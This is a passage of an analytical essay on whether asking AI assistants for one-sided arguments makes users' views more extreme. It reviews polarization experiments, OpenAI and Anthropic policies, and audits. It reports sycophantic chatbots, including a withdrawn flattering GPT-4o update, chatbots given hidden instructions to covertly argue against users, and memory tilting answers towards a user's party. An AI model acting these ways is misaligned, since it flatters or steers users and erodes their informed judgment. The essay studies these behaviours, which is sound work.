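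Counting queries also makes the search engine look more neutral than it was, because its users then chose which articles to open. They opened 4.48 articles on their own side and 3.28 on the other, so 58% were on their own side. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading agreeing answers and 79 seconds reading opposing ones, so 60% of that time went to agreeing answers. Clicks and reading time are different measures, but the two groups' reading may have been similarly tilted. The search engine matched words approximately, while the chatbots matched meaning, so a chatbot could have responded more closely to the slant of a question.

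In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 73 people a chatbot biased towards their own view and 75 people one biased against it. They created the bias by changing both the chatbot's instructions and the documents it drew on. The 75 chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral condition.

| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
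| Share of agreeing queries minus share of opposing queries | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Attitude change towards own side, on a six-point scale | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Share of agreeing essay sentences minus share of opposing ones | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |

The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the tilt in people's questions. Agreeable answers can therefore lead users to ask more one-sided questions, so steering is not a fixed habit. Some of the increase may be ordinary conversation. One participant's query began "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for the arguments for sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot. The coders would have counted such a reply as an agreeing query even if the idea came from the chatbot.

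The agreeing chatbot was also the only condition in which attitudes seemed to move further towards the side people started on. The shift of 0.27 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance compared with the neutral condition (p = 0.053). Users did not rate the agreeing chatbot as noticeably more biased than the neutral one, though they did notice when a chatbot disagreed with them. The disagreeing chatbot made essays more balanced but had little effect on questions or attitudes.

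Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4, and Leung and Urminsky used ChatGPT 3.5, both of which are several generations old. People may also word their questions differently now that chatbots are familiar. Someone who has to make three queries for an essay may ask differently from someone like the tenant, who asks because she wants to know.

### Choosing whether to look at all

Users choose whether to ask about a topic such as rent control, and research on partisan television suggests that this kind of choice reduces the effect of one-sided material. *Does Media Fragmentation Produce Mass Polarization?*, by Arceneaux and Johnson, describes an experiment in which some participants had to watch an opinionated political programme that matched or opposed their views, while others could choose what to watch. *The Informational Basis for Mass Polarization* (Leeper 2014) summarizes their work as showing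 that people who had to watch Fox News or MSNBC came away with quite different opinions, but that choice weakened this effect because people could turn to something else.

Arceneaux, Johnson and Cryderman (2013) point out in *Communication, Persuasion, and the Conditioning Value of Selective Exposure* that entertainment expanded along with partisan news, which made politics easier to avoid. Records of what people read online fit this account. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that partisan news sites were a tiny part of what people read and that visiting them did not increase polarization, as Kara-Yakoubian (2021) reports in *Exposure to partisan news is not associated with polarization, study finds*.

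This is a good reason to doubt that asking assistants for arguments will polarize a whole population, since most people may use them for recipes and homework. It is less reassuring about the people who do ask for arguments. The effect of partisan television fades partly because uninterested viewers stop watching, but the tenant has chosen to ask. Arceneaux and Johnson also expect people who seek out political programmes to be harder to influence, because they already have firm views and know many of the arguments. That may protect committed activists, but the tenant's view is mild and much of what the assistant tells her is new. The evidence on people who choose to watch is also mixed, and Leeper cites work by Levendusky in which partisan programmes had a larger effect on people who had chosen them.

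In his own experiment, Leeper studied people who choose what to read within a subject. Three hundred participants gave their opinion on whether to pay doctors for the services they perform or for how well their patients do. Some weeks later they had 15 minutes to read whatever they liked from 20 articles. For most participants, eight of the articles were about doctors' pay. In the balanced version, four of those supported paying for results and four opposed it. Half the participants read in the instructions that the issue affected their own health care, and the other half read that it probably would not affect them.

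With the balanced set, supporters who believed the issue mattered to them became 0.38 points more favourable, on a scale from -1 to +1, than a control group that read nothing about it. Opponents who believed this became 0.17 points less favourable. Among people who thought the issue did not matter to them, both sides moved towards the opposing view, supporters by 0.18 points and opponents by 0.14. So choice was followed by more extreme views only among people who thought the issue mattered to them.

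Each of those figures comes from about 20 people, and only the 0.38 is clearly distinguishable from zero. Support also fell by an average of 0.31 points across the whole study, so these supporters may have kept their views while similar people in the control group became less supportive. But when six of the eight articles opposed paying for results, supporters who thought the issue important also moved towards opposition.

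Steering doesn't explain the extremization that Leeper found. In the balanced version, supporters and opponents who thought the issue important chose nearly the same mix of articles, with slightly more in favour than against. Leeper concludes that the two groups judged what they read differently, which is biased processing. Both groups also became more certain, while people who thought the issue unimportant became less so. Velez and Liu found no such extremization on the issues people cared about most, but their participants were already near the end of the scale. Few people hold extreme views on Leeper's issue, which was how to pay doctors.

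If this applies to assistants, a user who cares about an issue could become more extreme without asking one-sided questions. But Leeper's participants could see headlines from both sides, which may be why their reading was so similar. An earlier Leeper experiment, with 176 students, is closer to what happens after a user asks a narrow question. All the available articles about health care reform and about US military action in Libya took the same side. Some students chose which articles to read, while others were assigned them.

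Students read about as much on each issue whether or not the articles agreed with them. Among students who could choose, those offered favourable articles and those offered opposing ones ended up 0.04 points apart on health care and 0.09 on Libya, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who had no choice, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.06. The gaps among students who could choose were not statistically significant, but they were also not reliably smaller than the gaps among those who couldn't. Having a choice may do little to keep people from being swayed when everything on offer comes from one side, as it largely would if the tenant asked only for arguments in favour. About a week later, the students' opinions had mostly returned to where they started.

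## Which arguments assistants return and how they frame them

If an assistant answers a one-sided question with only that side's arguments, the user is in much the same position as Leeper's students, who had only one side's articles to read. The fifth premise is that assistants do answer this way, and that they present the arguments in a form that favours the user. Developers have written relevant rules, but their models follow them imperfectly. Some of the one-sidedness may also come from what an assistant remembers about the tenant, regardless of what she asks.

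### From question to answer

An assistant goes through several steps before it replies. A one-sided question can narrow the range of arguments at each step, but the model can also widen it again.

When the tenant types "arguments for rent control" into ChatGPT, the model also receives the developer's standing instructions and, if she has left memory on, material from her earlier conversations. CITP notes that ChatGPT compiles this material even when users have not asked it to remember anything in particular. Researchers often test models through an API, which lets a program query the model directly, so they miss much of what shapes the answers ordinary users get.

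Next, the model could interpret her four words as a request for supporting points only, or as a clumsy way of asking what the debate is about. If it searches the web, it writes its own search terms, which may repeat her slant or remove it, as Bing's sometimes did. Slanted terms will return mostly supporters' pages, but the model, unlike a search engine, can add objections it learned in training.

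When composing an answer, the assistant selects which arguments to include, which comes first and how much space each gets. It could leave the objections out, put them in a closing caveat, or follow each with a rebuttal. Two answers can therefore contain the same arguments and still favour different sides. This is consistent with persuasive-argument theory, since an argument developed with an example will usually persuade more than one given only half a sentence.

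Each answer becomes part of the input for the next, because the model processes the conversation again every time the user asks a question. When a conversation grows too long for that, ChatGPT drops some of it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts, according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The user may not know which parts were dropped. If she raised an objection early on and has asked for supporting points ever since, the objection might be missing.

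### Three ways to ask about rent control

The tenant could request one side by asking for "arguments for rent control". She could also leave the question open by asking "is rent control right?", or assume that it is right by asking "why is rent control right?"

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets an objective point of view as the default for open questions. The model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each position space according to how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. On moral questions, the model should generally not take a stance. The sample answer to a question about whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has a paragraph on the benefits, one on the drawbacks and a sentence about the trade-off.

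When a user asks for only one side, however, OpenAI wants the model to "generally fulfill requests to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. In the approved answer, the assistant begins by arguing that low buildings keep residents connected to street life. In the answer marked as a violation, it refuses on the grounds that height limits could harm growth. By the same rule, the assistant should give the tenant her arguments for rent control.

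"Why is rent control right?" is harder to classify. OpenAI gives the objective default "user-level authority", which means that a user can switch it off, but only explicitly. (Weaker defaults, called guidelines, also give way to hints.) A user who asks this has requested reasons on one side, which seems explicit. But she may have had an open question in mind and worded it badly, as most of Leung and Urminsky's participants with slanted search terms seem to have done. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The premise that rent control is right is disputed rather than plainly false. A sensible reply would probably give the reasons supporters offer, attribute them to supporters, and mention that many economists disagree.

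| Request | What OpenAI's rules call for | Probable mix of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| "Arguments for rent control" | Make the case for it | One side, unless the model adds objections |
| "Is rent control right?" | The strongest arguments for each position | Both sides, though not necessarily in equal amounts |
| "Why is rent control right?" | Unclear, since it may or may not count as an explicit request for one side | Supporters' reasons, perhaps with a note that others disagree |

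OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide.

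The revised Spec gives reasons both for and against adding objections when the tenant asks only for arguments in favour. One passage that Mowshowitz quotes says the model should look beyond what users seem to want right now and consider how they might react if they learned something relevant, noticed a consequence they had missed or had more time to think. This could justify telling the tenant that rent control may discourage building. On the other hand, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one, says the model must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how many objections to volunteer about rent control seems to be one of those cases.

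Some subjects call for a caveat the user didn't request. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer in the 2025 version first acknowledges that his policies killed millions, then lists achievements such as industrialization. A request about rent control would hardly call for a similar caveat. Because the model will argue any side, users can also easily get the opposing case. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change her mind, it should argue for taxes. The tenant could make the same request about rent control, but she would have to think of it.

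An assistant can also give a one-sided answer to an open question because someone other than the user has configured it to. OpenAI lets companies that build applications on its models set a point of view, so a tenants' association could build a rent-control chatbot this way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to oppose affirmative action, and the approved answer to a user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action is no, followed by reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It sets a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, where such customization must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

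### Equal treatment of opposite requests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a constitution for its models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. Anthropic's more specific guidance on politics is in Claude's system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and should use neutral terms. It should also be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that people who hold it would accept the description.

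Anthropic has also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives", Fortune reports. Claude can therefore answer a one-sided request by mentioning an objection to rent control, but it should not press the tenant to reconsider. Both companies have a reason for such restraint, because an assistant that tried to talk every user out of their views would be pursuing an agenda of its own. But it means that the user's request still does much to determine which arguments the assistant returns.

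Anthropic's test of whether Claude treats political views equally uses pairs of opposite requests and has three measures. eWeek's article *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then to argue that the law weakens it.

- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged.
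- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments and nuance.
- Refusals is how often the model declines to answer.

Anthropic says a model would score poorly for even-handedness if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. In the late 2025 results that Fortune reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these models now have successors.

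That comparison is between two answers that would ordinarily go to two different people. Suppose the tenant, at +1, asks for arguments for rent control, and her neighbour, at -1, asks for arguments against it. Each gets four new arguments of equal quality and accepts three, so the tenant ends at +4 and the neighbour at -4. The two answers would deserve full marks for even-handedness, even though each person has read only one side. A high score does rule out the possibility that the assistant serves one camp better than the other.

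The second measure is more relevant to the tenant because it concerns the content of a single answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* charts it separately from even-handedness, so a model could score 95% for even-handedness and seldom mention the other side. According to eWeek, signs of acknowledgement include words such as "however" and "although", but an answer can contain those without giving the reader an objection she could use.

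The scores also depend on which model grades the answers. Anthropic had both Claude and GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two sometimes disagreed. Claude marked some pairs as uneven because one answer had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure, and it seemed to give such differences more weight than GPT-5 did. Anthropic has published its method and data so that others can repeat the test. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company also concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

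### What memory adds

Anthropic's test measures how answers change with the request, while CITP's audit of ChatGPT kept the request the same and varied the memory available to the model. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. Political scientists chose the questions, which included where the Senate candidates stood on corruption and how tariffs had affected the country. Participants reported their party, but the researchers did not give this information to ChatGPT.

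The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated each setting because ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, even when the setting stays the same. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Their input didn't show whether memory had been on.

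A personalized answer differed from an unpersonalized one by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale) more than two unpersonalized answers differed from each other. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (about 0.08 points). When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers.

This shift is small. If memory moves answers for Democrats and Republicans by 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions, the two groups' answers end up 0.20 apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one answer is picked at random from each group, the answer given to the Republican would be more favourable to Republicans about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

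The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized. CITP found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so a user who checked the links or watched for loaded language would probably not notice the slant. A researcher who only counted the arguments on each side might miss it too.

The result also matters for the fourth premise. Everyone asked the same questions, so the model must have drawn on what people had said in earlier conversations. If the tenant has spent months complaining to ChatGPT about her landlord, she might get an answer slightly favourable to rent control even when she asks an open question about it. CITP measured the effect of memory at one moment, so we don't know whether the effect grows as memory accumulates.

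Assistants probably draw on more than memory to personalize answers. Even with memory off, models can often see a user's full name, approximate location and information about how they use the product. The audit compared more personalization with less, and a comparison with truly anonymous answers could show a larger difference. Users can also write custom instructions that apply to all their conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examined how a user's inferred politics could affect ChatGPT's answers through memory and custom instructions.

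Such a slant conflicts with OpenAI's rules. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to never letting personalization in ChatGPT override any principle above the guideline level, and the default of objectivity is above that level. This commitment is among the Spec's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the 2026 version. OpenAI also states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

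The revision added rules about memory. The model should use what it remembers only where it is relevant and in proportion, and should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred about her, 日本時事新聞 reports. In one example, a user who once asked for help in resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants to order a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than ignore the earlier request or refuse the new one. The equivalent for rent control might be to ask the tenant whether she wants the case for it or an overview. The audit began two days after OpenAI published these rules, so it is a poor test of them.

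CITP describes its figures as preliminary and expects that they may change. The evidence that answers lean towards the user's party is also statistically weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001). Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying this variation think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. But Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

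### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy would add to the tilt, and early chatbots were prone to it. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five chatbots 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio ranged from 1.63 to 6.22 across the five.

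Some of this may not be sycophancy. The set had 199 statements in favour of the position and 134 against, so a chatbot that always supported the position, whatever the user thought, would have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The lowest ratio is barely above 1.5, though the average is well above it. The results are also dated. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model) and two small systems called Blenderbot and Godel.

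Newer models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, because it had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a blog about AI, quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users presumably like agreeable answers when they get them, so training a model on their immediate reactions will make such answers more common.

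More recently, Anthropic studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (figures quoted by Willison in May 2026), and described these two subjects as exceptions. The figures suggest that a model can be much more sycophantic on some subjects than on others, though they are not evidence about policy questions.

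Sycophancy probably makes little difference when the tenant asks for "arguments for rent control", since she will get mostly one side anyway. It could matter much more if she mentions that she likes rent control and then asks whether it is right. A sycophantic model would treat her remark as a request for agreement and give a one-sided answer to an open question. OpenAI's rule against inferring what users want to hear is aimed at this situation. Researchers who collected more than 16 million chatbot responses during the 2024 US election found a related weakness in the models, which were "sensitive to steering" (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The traits that models associated with each candidate also shifted over time, so an audit of any one version soon becomes outdated.

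### The pull towards mainstream views

Some writers, including Kotran, expect assistants to moderate people's views. Kotran credits the idea to a simulation that John Burn-Murdoch published in the Financial Times in March 2026, and also acknowledges Dan Williams, who wrote about AI and public opinion the same year. Part of Kotran's argument is that social media companies profit from engagement, while AI developers build first for lawyers, bankers, consultants and other professionals, who need accurate answers. Ordinary users, on this view, benefit from the accuracy that businesses pay for. Kotran gives the example of someone choosing a cold remedy while taking several prescription drugs. An assistant can check every ingredient against every condition, while a search engine leaves that work to the user.

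This is a good argument where facts are concerned. If the tenant believes something false about rent control, an assistant built for professionals will probably correct it, and a feed may not. But professionals also need one-sided material. A lawyer preparing a case wants the best arguments for the client, and would find a model that always gave both sides less useful. So customers who reward accuracy also reward a model that can argue whichever side they ask for. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that commercial pressure can also favour agreeable answers.

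OpenAI's rules give the moderation thesis some support. An answer that gives positions space according to acceptance and evidence will contain little from the fringe, so someone with a fringe view who asks an open question will mostly read arguments against that view. But the mainstream view on an issue may be far from the neutral midpoint. If experts mostly oppose rent control, for example, the answer might contain two arguments for it and six against. If all eight are new to a reader with no bias, the reader accepts half on each side, one for and three against, and moves by -2.

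| Reader's starting attitude | Attitude afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | Became more moderate |
| +1 | -1 | Changed sides, no more extreme than before |
| -1 | -3 | Became more extreme, amplifying the prior |

A pull towards expert opinion would therefore make people who strongly disagree with the experts less extreme, and people who mildly agree with them more extreme. It would not bring these three readers closer together, since they would all move by the same amount.

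A political lean in the assistant would work in much the same way. Digital Trends reports that a newspaper tested which side's arguments chatbots present and found that Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the others but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot marketed around Christian and conservative values, also frequently gave left-leaning answers. If this is typical, assistants would tend to strengthen the views of users on the left and weaken those of users on the right. This bias would differ from the tendency in the fifth premise, which favours whoever is asking.

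The moderation thesis is most convincing for people who ask open questions. Assistants give proportionate answers by default, but the tenant overrides that default when she asks for arguments in favour. If simulated users only asked chatbots what they thought of an issue, the simulation could show views converging on the mainstream and still not apply to her. To test the effect of steering, researchers would need to have simulated supporters ask for supporting arguments and opponents ask for opposing ones, then compare the results with those from the same users asking open questions.

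## What experiments with chatbots show about extremity and confidence

To test the prediction directly, researchers could recruit people with mild views on rent control, have half of them ask an ordinary assistant for arguments for their own side, and give the other half nothing to read. They could then compare how far each person had moved from neutral. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. In many other experiments, people have discussed politics with a chatbot, but the experiments differ in who decides what to ask and which side the assistant takes.

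| Assistant's stance | Researchers set the topic and the side | User decides what to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the user | Many experiments, some with thousands of people | One eight-week field experiment and one small laboratory group |
| Agrees with the user | Several experiments, with conflicting results | One trial and one small laboratory group |
| Neutral or two-sided | A few groups, mostly there for comparison | Comparisons with web search, which seldom measure extremity |

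The columns overlap a little, because participants usually type their own messages even when researchers have told the chatbot which side to take. The two small laboratory groups are from Sharma, Liao and Xiao's second experiment. The tenant belongs in the right-hand column. Her assistant hasn't been told to agree with her, but if it faithfully answers a request for "arguments for rent control", she will read much the same material as if it had been.

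### Chatbots that argue against the user

Most of the evidence comes from trials in which a chatbot tries to change people's minds. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue against the views of nearly 3,700 US adults on immigration or schools. Participants either read a single paragraph, read a message tailored to their background, debated with the chatbot for six turns, or answered questions meant to help them persuade themselves. According to Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, attitudes moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing side, and none of the other methods did much better than the single paragraph. Beliefs about facts can move further. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook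 and Rand (2024) report that personalized conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers.

These trials support the premise that arguments change attitudes. They are poor evidence about users who ask for arguments supporting their own views, because the chatbot argues against every participant's view. They can show that people moderate, switch sides or hold their views more strongly when challenged, but not that a chatbot's agreement made anyone more extreme.

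Arguments for a view people already hold may move them less than arguments against it. A tenant who favors rent control has probably heard more of the arguments for it than against it, so a persuasion trial that argues against people's views may overstate how far the same assistant could push her in the direction she already leans.

Defending a view might strengthen it, as restating one seemed to in the group experiments by Brauer and colleagues. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had some of their 527 participants argue for their own position on issues such as postal voting while a chatbot argued against it. These people moved towards the chatbot's side, and did so more than people who wrote an essay for their own position without a chatbot (d = 0.43). Only 58 people wrote essays of any kind,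 so the size of that difference is uncertain. Other participants argued against their own position while the chatbot defended it. Their stances moved less towards the other side (d = 0.20), and the chatbot made no detectable difference compared with an essay. Hearing a chatbot defend their view did not clearly harden it, though they were arguing the opposite case at the time.

A few experiments suggest that some people hold their views more strongly after a chatbot challenges them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 Turbo and giving the same facts. One framed the facts to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one was neutral. On average, people moved towards the position their chatbot favoured. But about a third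 of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, and some moved further towards their original preference.

Wise and colleagues call this a backfire effect and describe the study as exploratory. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so some would have moved away from the chatbot's position whatever it wrote. The study would show a backfire only if the share who moved away exceeded the share who moved in the same direction after talking to the neutral chatbot. The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, some because they did not reach the required six exchanges. People who dislike what a chatbot is telling them may be especially likely to stop.

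### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In persuasion trials, researchers make sure that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they don't. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. They gave one group's chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

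After eight weeks, attitudes in that group had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations compared with users of the unmodified chatbot. Another group used the unmodified chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The chatbot seldom made the hidden arguments. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received at least one hidden argument because of the instructions shifted by only 0.068 standard deviations.

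Deffuant and colleagues' simulated readers consult dozens of arguments on a single issue, which few real users seem to do in ordinary use. On this platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Someone who spends ten minutes asking about rent control is unusual. Her conversation would be about as long and focused as the open one, but the arguments would come from her own side.

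The experiment is also a weak test of whether views harden. People whose views were further from neutral did not resist the hidden arguments more than others. They may have changed their views less in the open conversation, but that result depended on the method of analysis. Because every group used an assistant, the experiment cannot show whether eight weeks of ordinary use made anyone more extreme.

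Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot. It presented a favourable view to some and weighed pros and cons for others. The favourable version left people 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. These are differences in average attitudes, though, so they combine critics of social media who softened with enthusiasts who became keener.

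### Chatbots that agree with the user

The strongest evidence for the prediction comes from three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, that Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate and affirm their perspective. A second group's chatbot questioned their beliefs and tried to open them to other views, and a third group's had no special instructions. The fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated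 this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People became more extreme and more certain in their views after talking to the agreeing chatbot, and less extreme and less certain after talking to the disagreeing one. They also preferred the agreeing chatbot and considered it unbiased, while they saw the disagreeing one as highly biased. Users whose views grow stronger in this way may therefore see no reason to consult other sources.

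The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared agreeable chatbots that supplied facts on the user's side with ones that only validated the user. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

Persuasive-argument theory predicts this, since praise adds nothing to the arguments a person holds. The result also means that removing flattery from an assistant would not remove the effect. If the tenant asks for the case for rent control and gets a dry, accurate list of points in favour, she still gets the arguments, which seemed to matter most. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes a similar result for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Attitudes depended strongly on whether the AI's search results favoured or opposed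 the system, and less on whether its tone was sycophantic.

One-sided material may also have the most effect on people who already agree with it. Karell and colleagues had people read AI summaries of historical events, some with a conservative slant. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports that the slanted summaries made opinions more conservative, but mostly among readers who already leaned that way. This strengthening of existing views fits the premise that people more readily accept arguments they agree with.

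The group that used an uninstructed chatbot is closer to everyday use. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and that the agreeing and disagreeing versions shifted attitudes only sometimes. So talking about gun control with an ordinary assistant did not make people noticeably more extreme. But nobody had told them to ask for arguments for one side, and an ordinary assistant's answers depend heavily on what people ask.

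Outside politics, agreeable chatbots can also make people surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that a single conversation with such a chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. It also made them more convinced that they were right, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an early version of this work compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one. Some of the difference could therefore come from the anti-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves.

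### Attempts to strengthen views that failed

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers had 1,968 people talk with GPT-4, which they had told to strengthen the person's stated view on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy, to weaken it, or to talk about something other than politics. They then measured how confident people were in their views. Conversations meant to weaken confidence did so for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen it had no detectable effect.

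Sevi and Mekik's conference abstract, *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appears to describe the same experiment more cautiously. It reports that confidence fell by about 4 percentage points and that 1,293 people took part both times. It also says that GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it strengthened it, whereas the other abstract reports no evidence of strengthening.

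*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) also found no detectable change in people's positions, whether a chatbot agreed or disagreed with them, though it was studying something else. Its 1,983 participants each chose a political issue that mattered to them and described their position. A GPT-4.1 chatbot posing as a Democrat or a Republican then agreed or disagreed with it. When the chatbot posed as a supporter of the other party and agreed with them, participants felt warmer towards that party and thought its position was closer to their own.

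*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave both sides. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more. Those whose chatbot reinforced their view used more agreeable language with their human partner, so the chatbot's agreement had evidently not made them more combative. Because each group had fewer than 30 people, and the human discussion took place before opinions were measured again, this experiment cannot show whether reinforcement alone makes views more extreme.

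### Why the results differ

The two main experiments had more in common than their titles suggest.

| | Rathje and colleagues | Sevi and Mekik |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the agreeing chatbot | Validate and affirm the person's perspective | Strengthen the person's stated view |
| Issues | Gun control, abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | Five, including housing, immigration and the economy |
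| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | GPT-4 |
| Comparison group | Talked about dogs and cats | Talked about something non-political |
| Outcomes | Extremity and certainty | Belief confidence |
| Measured | Before and after | After, and again 10 to 21 days later |

Sevi and Mekik's result conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' finding that certainty rose. It does not contradict the finding that agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme, because Sevi and Mekik measured confidence rather than extremity.

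Sample size probably doesn't explain why Sevi and Mekik's results differ from those of Rathje and colleagues. If their groups were equal in size, Sevi and Mekik had between 430 and 650 people in each, depending on which count applies, while Rathje and colleagues had about 270 in each group of their first experiment. It is also unlikely that the effect had faded, because Sevi and Mekik also measured confidence right after the conversation.

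A ceiling effect could explain why weakening worked and strengthening didn't. Suppose people start at 85 out of 100 for confidence, and any good argument moves them a tenth of the way towards the end of the scale it supports. A supporting argument then adds 1.5 points, while an equally persuasive opposing one subtracts 8.5, and only the larger change is easy to detect. Velez and Liu's participants started even nearer the top, so 85 is realistic for issues people care about. But certainty about gun control and abortion is presumably high too, and Rathje and colleagues still raised it, so the explanation works only if their participants started further from the top.

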